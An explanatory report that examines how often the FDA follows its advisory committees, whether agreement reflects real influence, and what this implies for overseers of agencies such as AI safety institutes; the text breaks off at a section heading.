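# Do purely advisory oversight bodies change the decisions of technical agencies?

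## What is an advisory overseer, and how can advice change a decision?

On 21 May 2025, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 5 to 4 that the benefits of Zusduri, a bladder cancer drug, did not outweigh its risks, the trade publication BioWorld reported. The FDA, which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, approved the drug three weeks later. The law allowed it to do so despite the vote.

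An advisory body is a group outside an agency's chain of command that gives advice the agency may lawfully reject. Governments attach these groups to technical agencies, which are public agencies whose decisions rest mainly on scientific or engineering judgement, such as whether a drug works or how much of a pollutant people can safely breathe. The FDA, for example, says it has 33 advisory committees, one of which, for medical devices, has 18 panels. A committee usually has nine standing members, who serve for one to four years. Most members are physicians, statisticians or other scientists, and most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative.

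An overseer is a body whose task is to scrutinise an agency's conduct. Some overseers can compel the agency to act, but an advisory overseer can't. The worry is that the agency will follow its advice only when it already agrees.

### Advice on a decision and scrutiny of conduct

The Zusduri committee answered one question about one product. It did not examine whether the FDA runs its reviews well or treats companies alike, and it could not have put those questions on its own agenda. According to *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a November 2024 policy brief from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, the FDA has sole discretion over which products go to a committee, what procedure the meeting follows and which topics the members discuss. The director of the division reviewing the product usually decides whether to involve a committee.

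Scrutinising an agency's conduct is a different job. An audit office, for example, typically chooses its own subject, examines many decisions and reports on how the agency behaves, including things the agency would rather not discuss.

Most of the numbers researchers have gathered concern advice on single decisions, because its effect is easier to measure. Researchers can compare a panel's vote on a drug with the agency's later ruling on the same drug. A recommendation to keep better records is harder to track, since the agency may adopt half of it, two years later, under another name. We therefore need a further argument before we can infer much about overseers of conduct from the FDA figures. A drug panel mostly offers expertise the agency wanted, while an overseer of conduct often brings criticism, which the agency has more reason to resist.

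### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most of these committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains that Congress passed the Act in 1972 because some committees seemed duplicative, inefficient and insufficiently overseen. The Act covers nearly any board, panel or task force that a federal agency or the President sets up or uses to get advice. It does not cover committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates or groups made up wholly of federal employees, and it exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve.

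A committee under the Act needs a charter, which the agency generally renews every two years, according to CSPI's *Strengthening advisory committees for public health*, a guide from a consumer advocacy group. The committee must announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead and hold them in public. However, the President or the head of the agency may close a meeting on grounds listed in a separate open-government law, and the government may withhold records exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, according to FHFA (1994), a legal opinion from the files of the US housing-finance regulator. A federal employee must chair or attend each meeting and may adjourn it whenever he or she thinks that is in the public interest. Membership must be fairly balanced in points of view. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024) states that the function of these committees "should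 be advisory only" and that officials make the decisions.

Balanced membership is harder to secure than a charter. In July 2026 an FDA panel voted in favour of several peptides widely advertised on social media, although FDA staff scientists had found little data showing that they are safe to use as medicines. Fortune (2026) reported that panel members with academic backgrounds mostly voted no but were outvoted by members who worked with peptides. Different but equally lawful appointments might have produced the opposite advice.

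Nearly all of these duties apply to the committee or to how the agency runs it, and they barely regulate what the agency does with the advice.

### Four powers

Overseers differ in what they can make happen, and four powers account for most of the difference:

- Being consulted. The agency asks for the body's view before it decides, either because a law obliges it to or because it chooses to.
- Publishing. The overseer can release its findings without the agency's consent (a publication right).
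- Requiring a response. The agency has a legal duty to answer the advice, usually in writing, by a deadline and with reasons for any departure (a mandatory response).
- Binding. The overseer can block, require or settle a decision.

A body can hold one power on the list without holding the ones before it. For example, an auditor may publish whatever it likes about decisions that nobody consulted it about.

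FDA committees hold the first power in a weak form, since the agency chooses when to ask. In 2023, by Arnold Ventures' count, the agency put 11 of the 55 novel drugs it approved before a committee. The committees have no publication right, but they debate in public and anyone may read the minutes, which gives their advice an audience. They do not control this publicity, because a federal officer calls the meetings. A committee with a new concern about an old drug cannot convene itself to raise it.

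The Act requires a response only to committees that advise the President. When such a committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. This requirement does not cover FDA panels, because they advise an agency. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees* reports that participants at an FDA listening session on committee reform asked the agency to explain its decisions when they diverge from the advice, which suggests that the FDA does not already have to do so in every case.

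The Act gives committees no binding power by default. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §1008* reproduces the provision, which says that committees serve solely for advice "unless otherwise specifically provided by statute or Presidential directive". Congress can therefore give a committee a veto by statute.

### AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are a newer kind of technical agency: government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand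 to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

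Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests advanced models and, according to NIST, has worked jointly with the American centre. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a centre of expertise and a regulator. Unlike the other two, it can enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models.

An institute of this kind advises others, but it is also an agency that somebody might want to oversee, as the American centre shows. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to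 report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring it prominence and money.

These questions concern the centre's conduct, and a panel of experts voting on a single model would not answer them. An outside overseer with access to the centre and the right to publish could at least have told the public what had changed, unless it had to wait for the centre to consult it. Which decisions advice could change is less clear at these institutes than at the FDA, because most of the American centre's work with companies is voluntary.

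### Three routes from advice to decision

Advice can change a decision by persuading the agency's staff, as when outside experts point out a flaw in a trial or a risk that the staff had underrated. FDA officials tend to describe the value of their committees this way. They stress the experts' discussion of the issues, as Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* notes. Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes", the yes-or-no verdicts that dominate coverage of the meetings.

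Advice can persuade an agency only if it contains something new and arrives while the agency can still use it. Arnold Ventures argues that a meeting about approving a product can come too late to inform the FDA's analysis, and that committees spend time on weaknesses in trial design that should have been addressed before the trial began. The drug Zusduri is a fairly good example. Every patient in its main trial received the drug, so there was no comparison group. According to Fierce Pharma's *UroGen's Zusduri wins FDA's blessing*, this single-arm design worried some committee members, while others were swayed by the prospect of sparing patients surgery. The manufacturer, UroGen, had already run the trial in 240 people by the time the committee met, so the committee could advise the FDA on how much the missing comparison group mattered but could not add one.

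Advice can also put pressure on an agency. An agency that remains unconvinced may still follow the advice because rejecting it could bring hostile headlines, questions from legislators, and perhaps material for a lawsuit. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of disagreements between the FDA and its committees and observed that approvals after a negative vote are rarer than the reverse but usually attract the most attention. It gave the example of selinexor, a myeloma drug costing $22,000 a month, which the FDA cleared after a committee voted 8 to 5 against accelerated approval. If agencies follow advice to avoid such attention, a negative vote probably puts more pressure on them than a positive one. Unpublished advice may persuade the official who reads it, but it is unlikely to embarrass anyone.

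Finally, an agency can anticipate advice and adjust before the advisers speak. Suppose FDA reviewers are inclined to approve a drug with a mild safety warning, but they expect the advisory committee to call for a stern one. They write the stern warning into their proposal before the meeting, and the committee endorses it. The committee's existence has changed the drug's label, even though the transcript shows only that the committee agreed with the agency.

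Outsiders can detect the influence of advice more easily at some stages than at others. The public record of an FDA case usually begins with the briefing papers that staff release before the meeting and ends with the decision. Persuasion and pressure both act between those two points, so a researcher can look for their effects by comparing the agency's positions before and after. The comparison alone does not show which of the two caused a change. That requires knowing the agency's reasons, and an agency under pressure has a motive to say it was persuaded. Anticipation acts before the record begins, so the first public document already includes the adjustment, and only internal drafts or candid interviews would reveal it. If anticipation worked perfectly, the advisers and the agency would never disagree, and the advisers would look superfluous.

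An agency that expects a "no" may also evade the advice by not holding the meeting, which leaves no vote to count.

### Concordance and influence

Concordance is the share of cases in which the agency's action matches the advice, and discordance is the share in which it does not. Influence is the difference between what the agency did and what it would have done without the advice. If the FDA has already decided to refuse a drug and its committee then votes against approval, the case counts as concordant even though the advice had no influence.

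Something close to this happened with deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting condition. The FDA rejected it in July 2025, then agreed to review a revised application, BioPharma Dive reported. Before the committee met in July 2026, FDA reviewers released papers concluding that the main trial had missed its primary goal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*. The committee voted 9 to 3 that the evidence of effectiveness fell short. The FDA refused the therapy again in November. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reported that the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding (the rule that keeps participants or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment) and changes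 to the statistical plan after the fact. It is hard to find a point at which the committee changed anything, although the lopsided vote may have made the refusal easier to defend. A table of votes and decisions would still list this case as a success for the committee.

The peptide votes would be a better test because the panel and staff disagreed. Even so, a decision in the panel's favour could instead reflect the influence of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had championed the substances.

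Published studies do not always distinguish concordance from influence. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's decisions agreed with 40 of 60 negative votes on first approvals, and they took the "consistent alignment" between votes and actions to suggest that committees play a key role in the agency's decisions. Committees may well play that role, but the same alignment would appear if they and the FDA had simply read the same data and reached the same conclusions. Daval and colleagues are more careful about disagreement. They do not treat every discordant case as an override, meaning a decision against the advice the agency received, because many of the approvals that followed a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have emerged.

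Discordance between a committee's vote and the agency's decision can also hide the committee's influence. The FDA approved Zusduri against its committee's vote, based on a result the committee had already weighed. Tumours had disappeared at three months in 78% of the 223 patients whom the investigators could assess (FDA, 2025). But the approval came with a commitment that UroGen would finish the trial to "further characterize" the drug's clinical benefit, which is roughly what the doubters on the committee had been unsure about. The FDA might have demanded this anyway, and we can't tell from the vote count whether it would have.

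## How often does the FDA follow its advisory committees?

The FDA "generally follows" its committees' recommendations, according to its *Pediatric Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2026). Studies comparing committee votes with later FDA decisions mostly support this, finding agreement rates from 72% to 88%. All of these rates are below the "more than 90%" that Audrey Zhang, who led the largest study, told BioWorld she had often heard quoted (*FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but*, 2019).

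How long a research team waits before looking up the FDA's decision changes the agreement rate only a little, but it can reverse the finding on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

### What the researchers counted

The FDA did not follow its advisory committee's vote in 83 (22%) of the 376 meetings that Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) analysed in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. The study covered meetings from 2008 through 2015 on drugs, devices and other medical products. The team reduced each meeting to one yes-or-no vote and compared it with what the FDA did over the following year. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 404 of the 759 meetings in that period included a voting question, and the 376 were drawn from those. The committee voted on a new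 product in 271 meetings, on a new use for an existing product in 78, and on a safety action, such as adding a warning or withdrawing the product, in 27.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only prescription drugs but a longer period, 2010 to 2021. In 82 of the 409 meetings it identified, the committee did not vote on any regulatory action because the FDA had wanted a discussion of something like trial design. The study also excluded ties, votes that a later vote replaced, and a handful of unusual questions. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%.

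*Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006), a letter to *The Lancet* from three researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen, found that within 12 months the FDA had acted inconsistently with 20 of 71 committee votes, or 28%. Daval and colleagues cite this as a result for 1997 to 2006. The letter uses meetings from those years for other purposes, but the 28% is based only on votes from 2001 to 2004. With so few votes, the margin of error runs from about 19% to 40%, so the true rate may have been no higher than the one Zhang and colleagues found for later years.

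3D Communications, a firm that coaches companies for committee meetings, compared committee votes on drug, biologic and device applications from 2017 through 2022 with the FDA's first decision after each vote. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the two agreed in 86% of 133 cases. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement across 88 drug votes.

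| Count | Votes | Years of the votes | When the FDA's action was checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 71 | 2001–2004 | Within 12 months | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 | 2008–2015 | Within a year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs only | 215 | 2010–2021 | At one year | 86% |
| Daval and colleagues, all votes | 298 | 2010–2021 | 30 November 2022 | 88% |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 133 | 2017–2022 | First decision after the meeting | 86% |
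| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 | 2017–2021 | Within 12 months | 85% |

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 empirical studies. Close agreement between committees and the FDA was among the most consistent results, and independent teams had found it. However, the teams' data overlap. Any count of drug votes from 2010 to 2015 includes many of the same votes as Zhang and colleagues' count, and the three most recent counts in the table all cover 2017 to 2021. The six rows are therefore weaker evidence than six separate samples would be.

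Pink Sheet presented the 86% as a rise from 78% in 2008–2015, but I would not put much weight on the rise. Some of it arises because 3D Communications looked only at applications, whereas Zhang and colleagues included votes on safety actions, where disagreement was much more common. Without the safety votes, the agreement rate Zhang and colleagues found is 80%. The remaining gap of about six points is near the edge of what chance could produce in samples of this size. Daval and colleagues, who used one method throughout, found agreement fairly steady from 2010 to 2021, with a low of 73% in 2014.

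Researchers must use some judgement to reduce a meeting to a single vote. Committees often vote on several questions, and Daval and colleagues counted the result as a yes if members endorsed the drug for any use. A panel that backed a drug for the sickest patients but opposed it for everyone else would count as supporting it. The team could not systematically check whether the FDA then approved the narrow use or the broad one. Zhang told Brennan that her method loses the hesitation members express while voting. The studies also treated ties differently. Daval and colleagues excluded five of them (the FDA approved four of the five products), while Chaudhry and colleagues counted every tie as a disagreement.

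The FDA also writes the questions its committees vote on. In July 2026 it asked a panel whether deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had been shown to work against the heart disease that accompanies the condition. Rao (2026) points out in *The FDA AdComm Reboot* that the agency did not directly ask about the therapy's broader effect on skeletal muscle. The panel's 9 to 3 vote against the therapy therefore applies only to the heart disease question.

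### Split votes and safety warnings

The FDA departs from some kinds of advice much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger the share of committee members who voted with the majority, the more likely the FDA was to do what the majority wanted. They detected no association between FDA disagreement and members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers or newspaper coverage in the six months before the meeting.

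This may be because the FDA gives more weight to emphatic advice, or because clear data produce both a lopsided vote and an easy decision. Public Citizen found no such pattern in its earlier sample, but that sample had only 20 departures from committee advice, so it could easily have missed one.

A close vote is also weak evidence of what a committee thinks. The panel on Zusduri, a bladder cancer drug, voted against it by a margin of one, and the FDA approved it. If one member had switched sides, the approval would count as following the panel's advice.

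Safety votes were the other exception. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from 13 of 27 (48%), and in 12 of those 13 it did not take a recommended safety step within a year. Daval and colleagues found only 3 departures in 26 votes, and in all three the FDA also declined to act. One of the three was a recommendation to stop over-the-counter sales of epinephrine for nebulisers. Daval and colleagues' longer follow-up probably explains part of the difference, since a one-year limit counts a label change that takes 18 months as a refusal. The two teams also covered different years and products.

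In 73 of the 83 departures, the committee wanted the FDA to do something new and the FDA did not do it within the year. These studies class declining to approve a drug as more restrictive and declining to add a warning as less restrictive, though both leave things as they were. The safety votes therefore complicate the common summary that the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the agency may be protecting its credibility by holding back from new actions of any kind. The paper also offers the more practical explanation that a committee has to vote on the day with the data in front of it, whereas the FDA can ask the company for another study and wait.

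### Is the FDA stricter or more lenient than its advisers?

Zhang and colleagues found that when the FDA departed from its committees' advice, its decision was more restrictive than the advice 75% of the time. An earlier study by McCormack, summarised by Forrest and colleagues, similarly found that in 81% of disagreements from 2010 to 2015, the FDA withheld approval from a product its committee had supported. Daval and colleagues, however, reported that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval.

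Daval and colleagues' data resolve most of this conflict because the team checked each new drug's approval status twice, one year after the vote and again in November 2022.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved at one year | Not approved at one year | Approved by November 2022 | Not approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 | 22 | 142 | 5 |
| Against | 8 | 58 | 20 | 40 |

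At one year there were 30 departures, of which 22 (73%) were refusals or delays after a favourable vote, almost exactly the share Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 there were 25, of which 20 (80%) were approvals after an unfavourable vote. The totals differ slightly because the later count leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.

Over time, a drug in this table can move from rejected to approved, but not the other way. A company whose drug the FDA has turned down can usually run another trial and apply again, whereas an approval settles the application. If the FDA later approves a drug it had rejected, the case changes from a disagreement to an agreement if the committee backed the drug, and from an agreement to a disagreement if the committee opposed it.

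At least 15 drugs made the first of these moves between the two checks, and at least 12 made the second. Overall agreement on new drugs rose only from 86% to 88% because the moves nearly cancelled out. Outcomes also changed over time among the drugs and devices that Zhang and colleagues studied. The FDA initially withheld approval from 48 new products that had won a favourable vote, but 29 of them later reached the market.

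The one-year figures are a better measure of how the FDA responds to advice. Among drugs that gained approval, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. In 700 days a company can finish another trial, and an approval based on that trial doesn't contradict a committee that found the earlier evidence too weak. The committee may even have asked for the new evidence. For example, one panel voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a form of breast cancer until more trial results arrived. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. Comparing only the vote and the outcome would count this as a departure from the panel's advice, even though the FDA followed it.

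The FDA did override its committees on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. The committees voted to delay both until trial results came in, but the FDA approved them before the results were available.

A one-year limit, however, counts slow agreement as refusal. If the FDA accepts the committee's view of a drug but delays approval for 14 months because of a problem at the factory, the case counts as a refusal. The ideal rule would depend on whether the FDA had important new evidence when it decided, but applying it would require reading each file. The closest cases in the data are eight drugs that the FDA took back to a committee for a second vote. Six had lost the first vote, but all eight won the second, and the FDA approved them. According to Daval and colleagues, the FDA far more often approved a drug without a second vote after its advisers had voted against it.

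Another reason to be careful with the finding that most early departures are restrictive is that committees vote yes much more often than no, which gives the FDA more yes votes to depart from. By Daval's figures, the FDA had departed from 15% of favourable votes on new drugs and 12% of unfavourable ones at one year. Among all the votes in the Zhang study, the FDA was more restrictive after 23% of favourable votes, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). That implies that there were roughly 270 favourable votes and 106 unfavourable ones, and that the FDA departed from about 20% of the unfavourable votes. Public Citizen likewise found that the FDA was no more likely to override a favourable vote than an unfavourable one.

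Within the first year, the FDA is about as likely to follow a committee's recommendation to approve a product as a recommendation to reject one. It still approves somewhat fewer products than its advisers would, because it overrules a similar fraction of each and committees recommend approval more often.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two bodies that both say yes most of the time will often agree even if neither pays attention to the other, so an 88% agreement rate doesn't by itself show that the FDA follows its committees' advice. If the FDA had approved every new drug in Daval's later table without reading any advice, it would have matched 147 of 207 votes, or 71%.

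Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the agreement researchers observed with the agreement they would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The calculation for the November 2022 figures goes as follows:

1. Committees voted in favour of 147 of the 207 drugs, or 71%. The FDA approved 162, or 78%.
2. If the FDA's approvals had no relation to the votes, both would say yes in 0.71 × 0.78, or about 56% of cases. Both would say no in 0.29 × 0.22, or about 6%.
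3. Expected agreement is therefore about 62%.
4. Observed agreement was 182 of 207, or 88%, which is 26 percentage points above chance. The most it could have exceeded chance is 38 points.
5. Kappa is 26 divided by 38, or about 0.68.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The FDA and its committees therefore reached about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0.69 in the one-year table, so the level of agreement, unlike the direction of the departures, hardly depends on when the researchers looked.

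The same correction makes the older figures less impressive. If about 270 of the 376 votes in the Zhang study were favourable, an agency that always decided in the product's favour would have matched 72% of them, compared with the FDA's actual 78%. Kappa is roughly 0.5, well above chance but clearly lower than for new drugs in the Daval study.

Raw agreement rates can mislead when comparing groups of applications. In the 3D Communications data, the FDA agreed with its committees on 88% of applications under priority review, a faster track for drugs that promise a major advance, and on 85% under standard review. But committees backed about four in five priority applications and only about half of standard ones, so more agreement would be expected by chance under priority review. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.66 for priority applications and 0.70 for standard ones,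 a difference too small to mean much.

Within a year, the FDA approved 85% of new drugs that won their advisory committee's vote and 12% of those that lost it. Over the whole follow-up period, drugs with a favourable vote gained approval at about nine times the rate of drugs without one. These associations are strong, but they do not measure how much the votes influenced the FDA's decisions. Forrest and colleagues found only one study designed to estimate that influence, by Lavertu and Weimer.

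### The 2025 and 2026 votes

In 2025 the FDA went against its advisers 3 of 7 times (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved Zusduri and GSK's cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, a treatment for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc, after a positive vote.

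Public records match the total of seven if each drug application counts separately. The panel on SI-6603 met in January. The FDA's *2025 Meeting Materials, Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2025) lists cancer panels on 20 and 21 May and on 17 July. The May panels considered four applications, including Zusduri, and the July panel considered Blenrep. The seventh application was for Rexulti, an antipsychotic that its makers wanted to sell for post-traumatic stress disorder. A committee voted 10 to 1 in July that they had not shown it worked, and the FDA rejected the application in September, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. If the Jefferies count is right, the FDA also followed the votes on the other three applications from May.

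Seven votes is a small sample. If the FDA's true rate of departure were still 16%, the chance of it going against three or more of seven votes, as it did in 2025, would be about 9%. At the 22% rate that Zhang and colleagues found, the chance would be about 18%. If one member of the Zusduri panel had voted the other way, the count would have been two of seven, and the chance of two or more at the 16% rate is about 31%.

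The direction of the departures is a little more surprising than their number. 3D Communications found only six approvals against a committee's advice in 133 cases over six years, but there were two in seven cases in 2025. At the earlier rate, two or more in seven would occur about 4% of the time. This comparison is somewhat suspect because the result prompted it. Still, the FDA approved Zusduri three weeks after the vote and Blenrep less than six months after, which left little time for the kind of new evidence that explains many of the approvals in Daval's later table.

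The 2026 sample is also small, and it is unusual. After a nine-month gap, the FDA resumed advisory committee meetings around the start of May, when a cancer panel considered two AstraZeneca drugs (BioSpace, *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*). In June, a panel unanimously supported Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). At the end of July, advisers voted against deramiocel and, a day later, backed RP1, a melanoma therapy, by 10 to 3 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). Deramiocel already counts as a match because the FDA rejected it again in November, after the vote (Wu).

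When Daval and colleagues calculated their agreement rate, they left out votes on which substances pharmacies may use to make up medicines themselves. The July votes on peptides were of this type, so they would not count under the same rules. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reports two of them, both 8 to 6 in favour.

Under a one-year rule, the rate for 2026 will not be final until the summer of 2027. An approval settles a case immediately, but a refusal may become an approval within the year. Even the final rate will be hard to compare with earlier ones. The FDA had already rejected deramiocel once and RP1 twice, and had initially declined to review Moderna's vaccine. Its commissioner and the head of its biologics centre both left in the spring. If the agency now approves one of these products, the decision will count as agreement with the committee, even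 though the new leaders may have wanted to reverse the earlier decision before the committee met.

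## Does agreement show that the advice changed the decision?

An agency and its advisers can agree for several reasons, most of which don't involve the advice changing the decision. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of committee votes on drugs, and they offered three explanations. The committees may often convince the FDA, they may accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the meetings to favour the decision it wants. A fourth possibility is that both sides read the same evidence and reach the same conclusion.

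Shared evidence probably accounts for much of the agreement, because most votes are lopsided. *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, a McKinsey analysis by Ma, Singh and colleagues, examined 63 votes between 2001 and 2010 on whether to approve a new drug. In 55 of them, about two-thirds or more of the members voted the same way. When the data are clear enough for most of a dozen outside experts to agree, FDA staff will probably reach the same conclusion.

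The agency may also influence the committee. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports that FDA staff send committee members briefing papers two to three weeks before a meeting. Members therefore usually know what worries the staff before they vote, and a well-argued staff review may persuade them. The vote and the decision would then match because the FDA had convinced its advisers.

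### Two agencies with the same record

Suppose two agencies each decide 100 cases after hearing from a committee, and each ends up agreeing with its committee in 88. Agency A has never changed its mind because of the advice, while Agency B has done so 20 times.

| Invented figures, 100 cases each | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the committee before and after the meeting | 88 | 68 |
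| Disagreed before the meeting, then followed the committee | 0 | 20 |
| Disagreed before and after the meeting | 12 | 12 |
| Final decisions that match the advice | 88 | 88 |

A researcher who compares votes with final decisions sees only the bottom row, where the agencies look identical. Telling them apart requires knowing what each agency thought before the meeting. Agency A at first disagreed with its committee in 12 cases and never changed its position, while Agency B at first disagreed in 32 and changed its position in 20.

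An 88% agreement rate is therefore consistent with almost any level of influence. Out of 100 decisions, the advice could have changed all 88 that matched it or none of them.

The example assumes that the advice caused every change of mind after a meeting, although a company might have sent in new data at the same time. It also ignores any changes the agency made before the meeting because it expected objections.

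Some FDA cases resemble the 32 disputed ones. In March 2024 the agency released fairly negative briefing papers on three cancer products two days before its oncology committee met. The committee still backed all three, persuaded by its specialists in the diseases concerned, according to Citeline's *The Dog That Didn't Bark*. The FDA later approved all three. The committee may well have changed these decisions, although staff can criticise an application and still intend to approve it. The cases drew attention because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often advice changes a decision.

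The best way to test whether advice changes decisions would be to compare staff briefing papers with votes and outcomes across many meetings, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The staff's view before the meeting does not appear among the factors examined in the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed.

### Who chooses the cases, the questions and the members

The FDA's choice of which products to send to a committee could raise or lower the agreement rate. If officials mostly send hard cases, they and the committee will disagree more often than they would over a typical product. If officials avoid committees that they expect to oppose them, the observed agreement rate will be too high. Forrest and colleagues warn that selective use of committees may have produced part of the observed agreement.

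Ma and colleagues thought lopsided screening was unlikely, because committees endorsed 78% of products and the FDA approved about 75% of applications. But the FDA could screen heavily without changing the proportion of good products that committees see. If 75 of 100 applications deserve approval, and the FDA handles the 60 easiest approvals and the 20 easiest refusals alone, the committee sees 15 good products and 5 bad ones, which is still 75% good. The similar percentages also do not show whether officials avoid committees that are likely to disagree with them.

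Chance can produce long runs of identical verdicts that also look like selection. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Advisory Committees Just Can't Say "No"* reported 12 favourable votes in a row, while Citeline's *US FDA's ODAC* described more than two years in which the oncology committee backed no new drug application. In Daval and colleagues' data, committees voted yes on 68% of new drugs. At that rate, a sequence of 219 votes, the number in their data, has roughly an even chance of containing 12 favourable votes in a row.

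Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA's voting questions vary widely in wording and substance. For the opioid Zohydro, the FDA asked whether the evidence supported approval. For the cancer drug olaparib, committee members had to choose between approval now and a delay until results from another trial were available. For aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, the FDA listed several supporting analyses and asked whether, in light of them, it was "reasonable" to treat one trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. That wording arguably favored a yes vote, but ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

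A committee can also answer a different question from the one the FDA eventually decides. Officials told the aducanumab committee that they were not considering accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. They then used that route, Pink Sheet reported. The case counts as a disagreement, and the members did find the evidence weak, but the FDA never asked for their advice on accelerated approval. Nobody has measured how much the wording of questions matters across many meetings, and Daval and colleagues suggest it as a topic for future research.

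In Daval and colleagues' long-term figures, the FDA followed favourable votes on new drugs far more often than unfavourable ones. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, infers from this that the FDA is really asking its committees, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). However, the gap appeared only after the first year, as more drugs gained approval, which weakens her inference.

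Officials can also shape the advice by choosing temporary members, who join particular meetings because they have relevant expertise. Chaudhry and colleagues counted 658 temporary and 657 permanent voting members at 88 meetings about drugs from 2017 to 2021. If officials used the temporary places to recruit allies, we would expect temporary members to agree with the FDA more often than permanent ones.

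The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's action slightly more often than the permanent members' did, in 77 meetings (87.5%) compared with 71 (80.7%). In 18 meetings only one of the groups matched the FDA, and in 12 of those it was the temporary members. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Even a real difference might only mean that specialists in a disease tend to read the data as the FDA's own specialists do.

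The disagreements also fit poorly with the idea that the FDA recruits temporary members to secure votes for approval. In 9 of the 11 meetings where the temporary members and the FDA disagreed, the temporary members favoured putting or keeping the product on the market and the FDA did not.

Other evidence suggests that a committee's membership could still change the result of a close vote. Daval and Kesselheim describe a study of drug meetings from 1997 to 2012 in which, compared with permanent experts without conflicts of interest, consumer representatives had 25% to 30% lower odds of voting for approval and patient representatives had 26% to 54% higher odds. In another study they describe, members with financial ties only to the company behind the product were more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to the company's competitors were not.

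Outsiders can't easily check how the FDA handles such ties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the FDA publish how it determines whether members have financial conflicts. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, say the agency has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations take drug-company money than to conflicts among its scientific members.

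### What Lavertu and Weimer could and could not show

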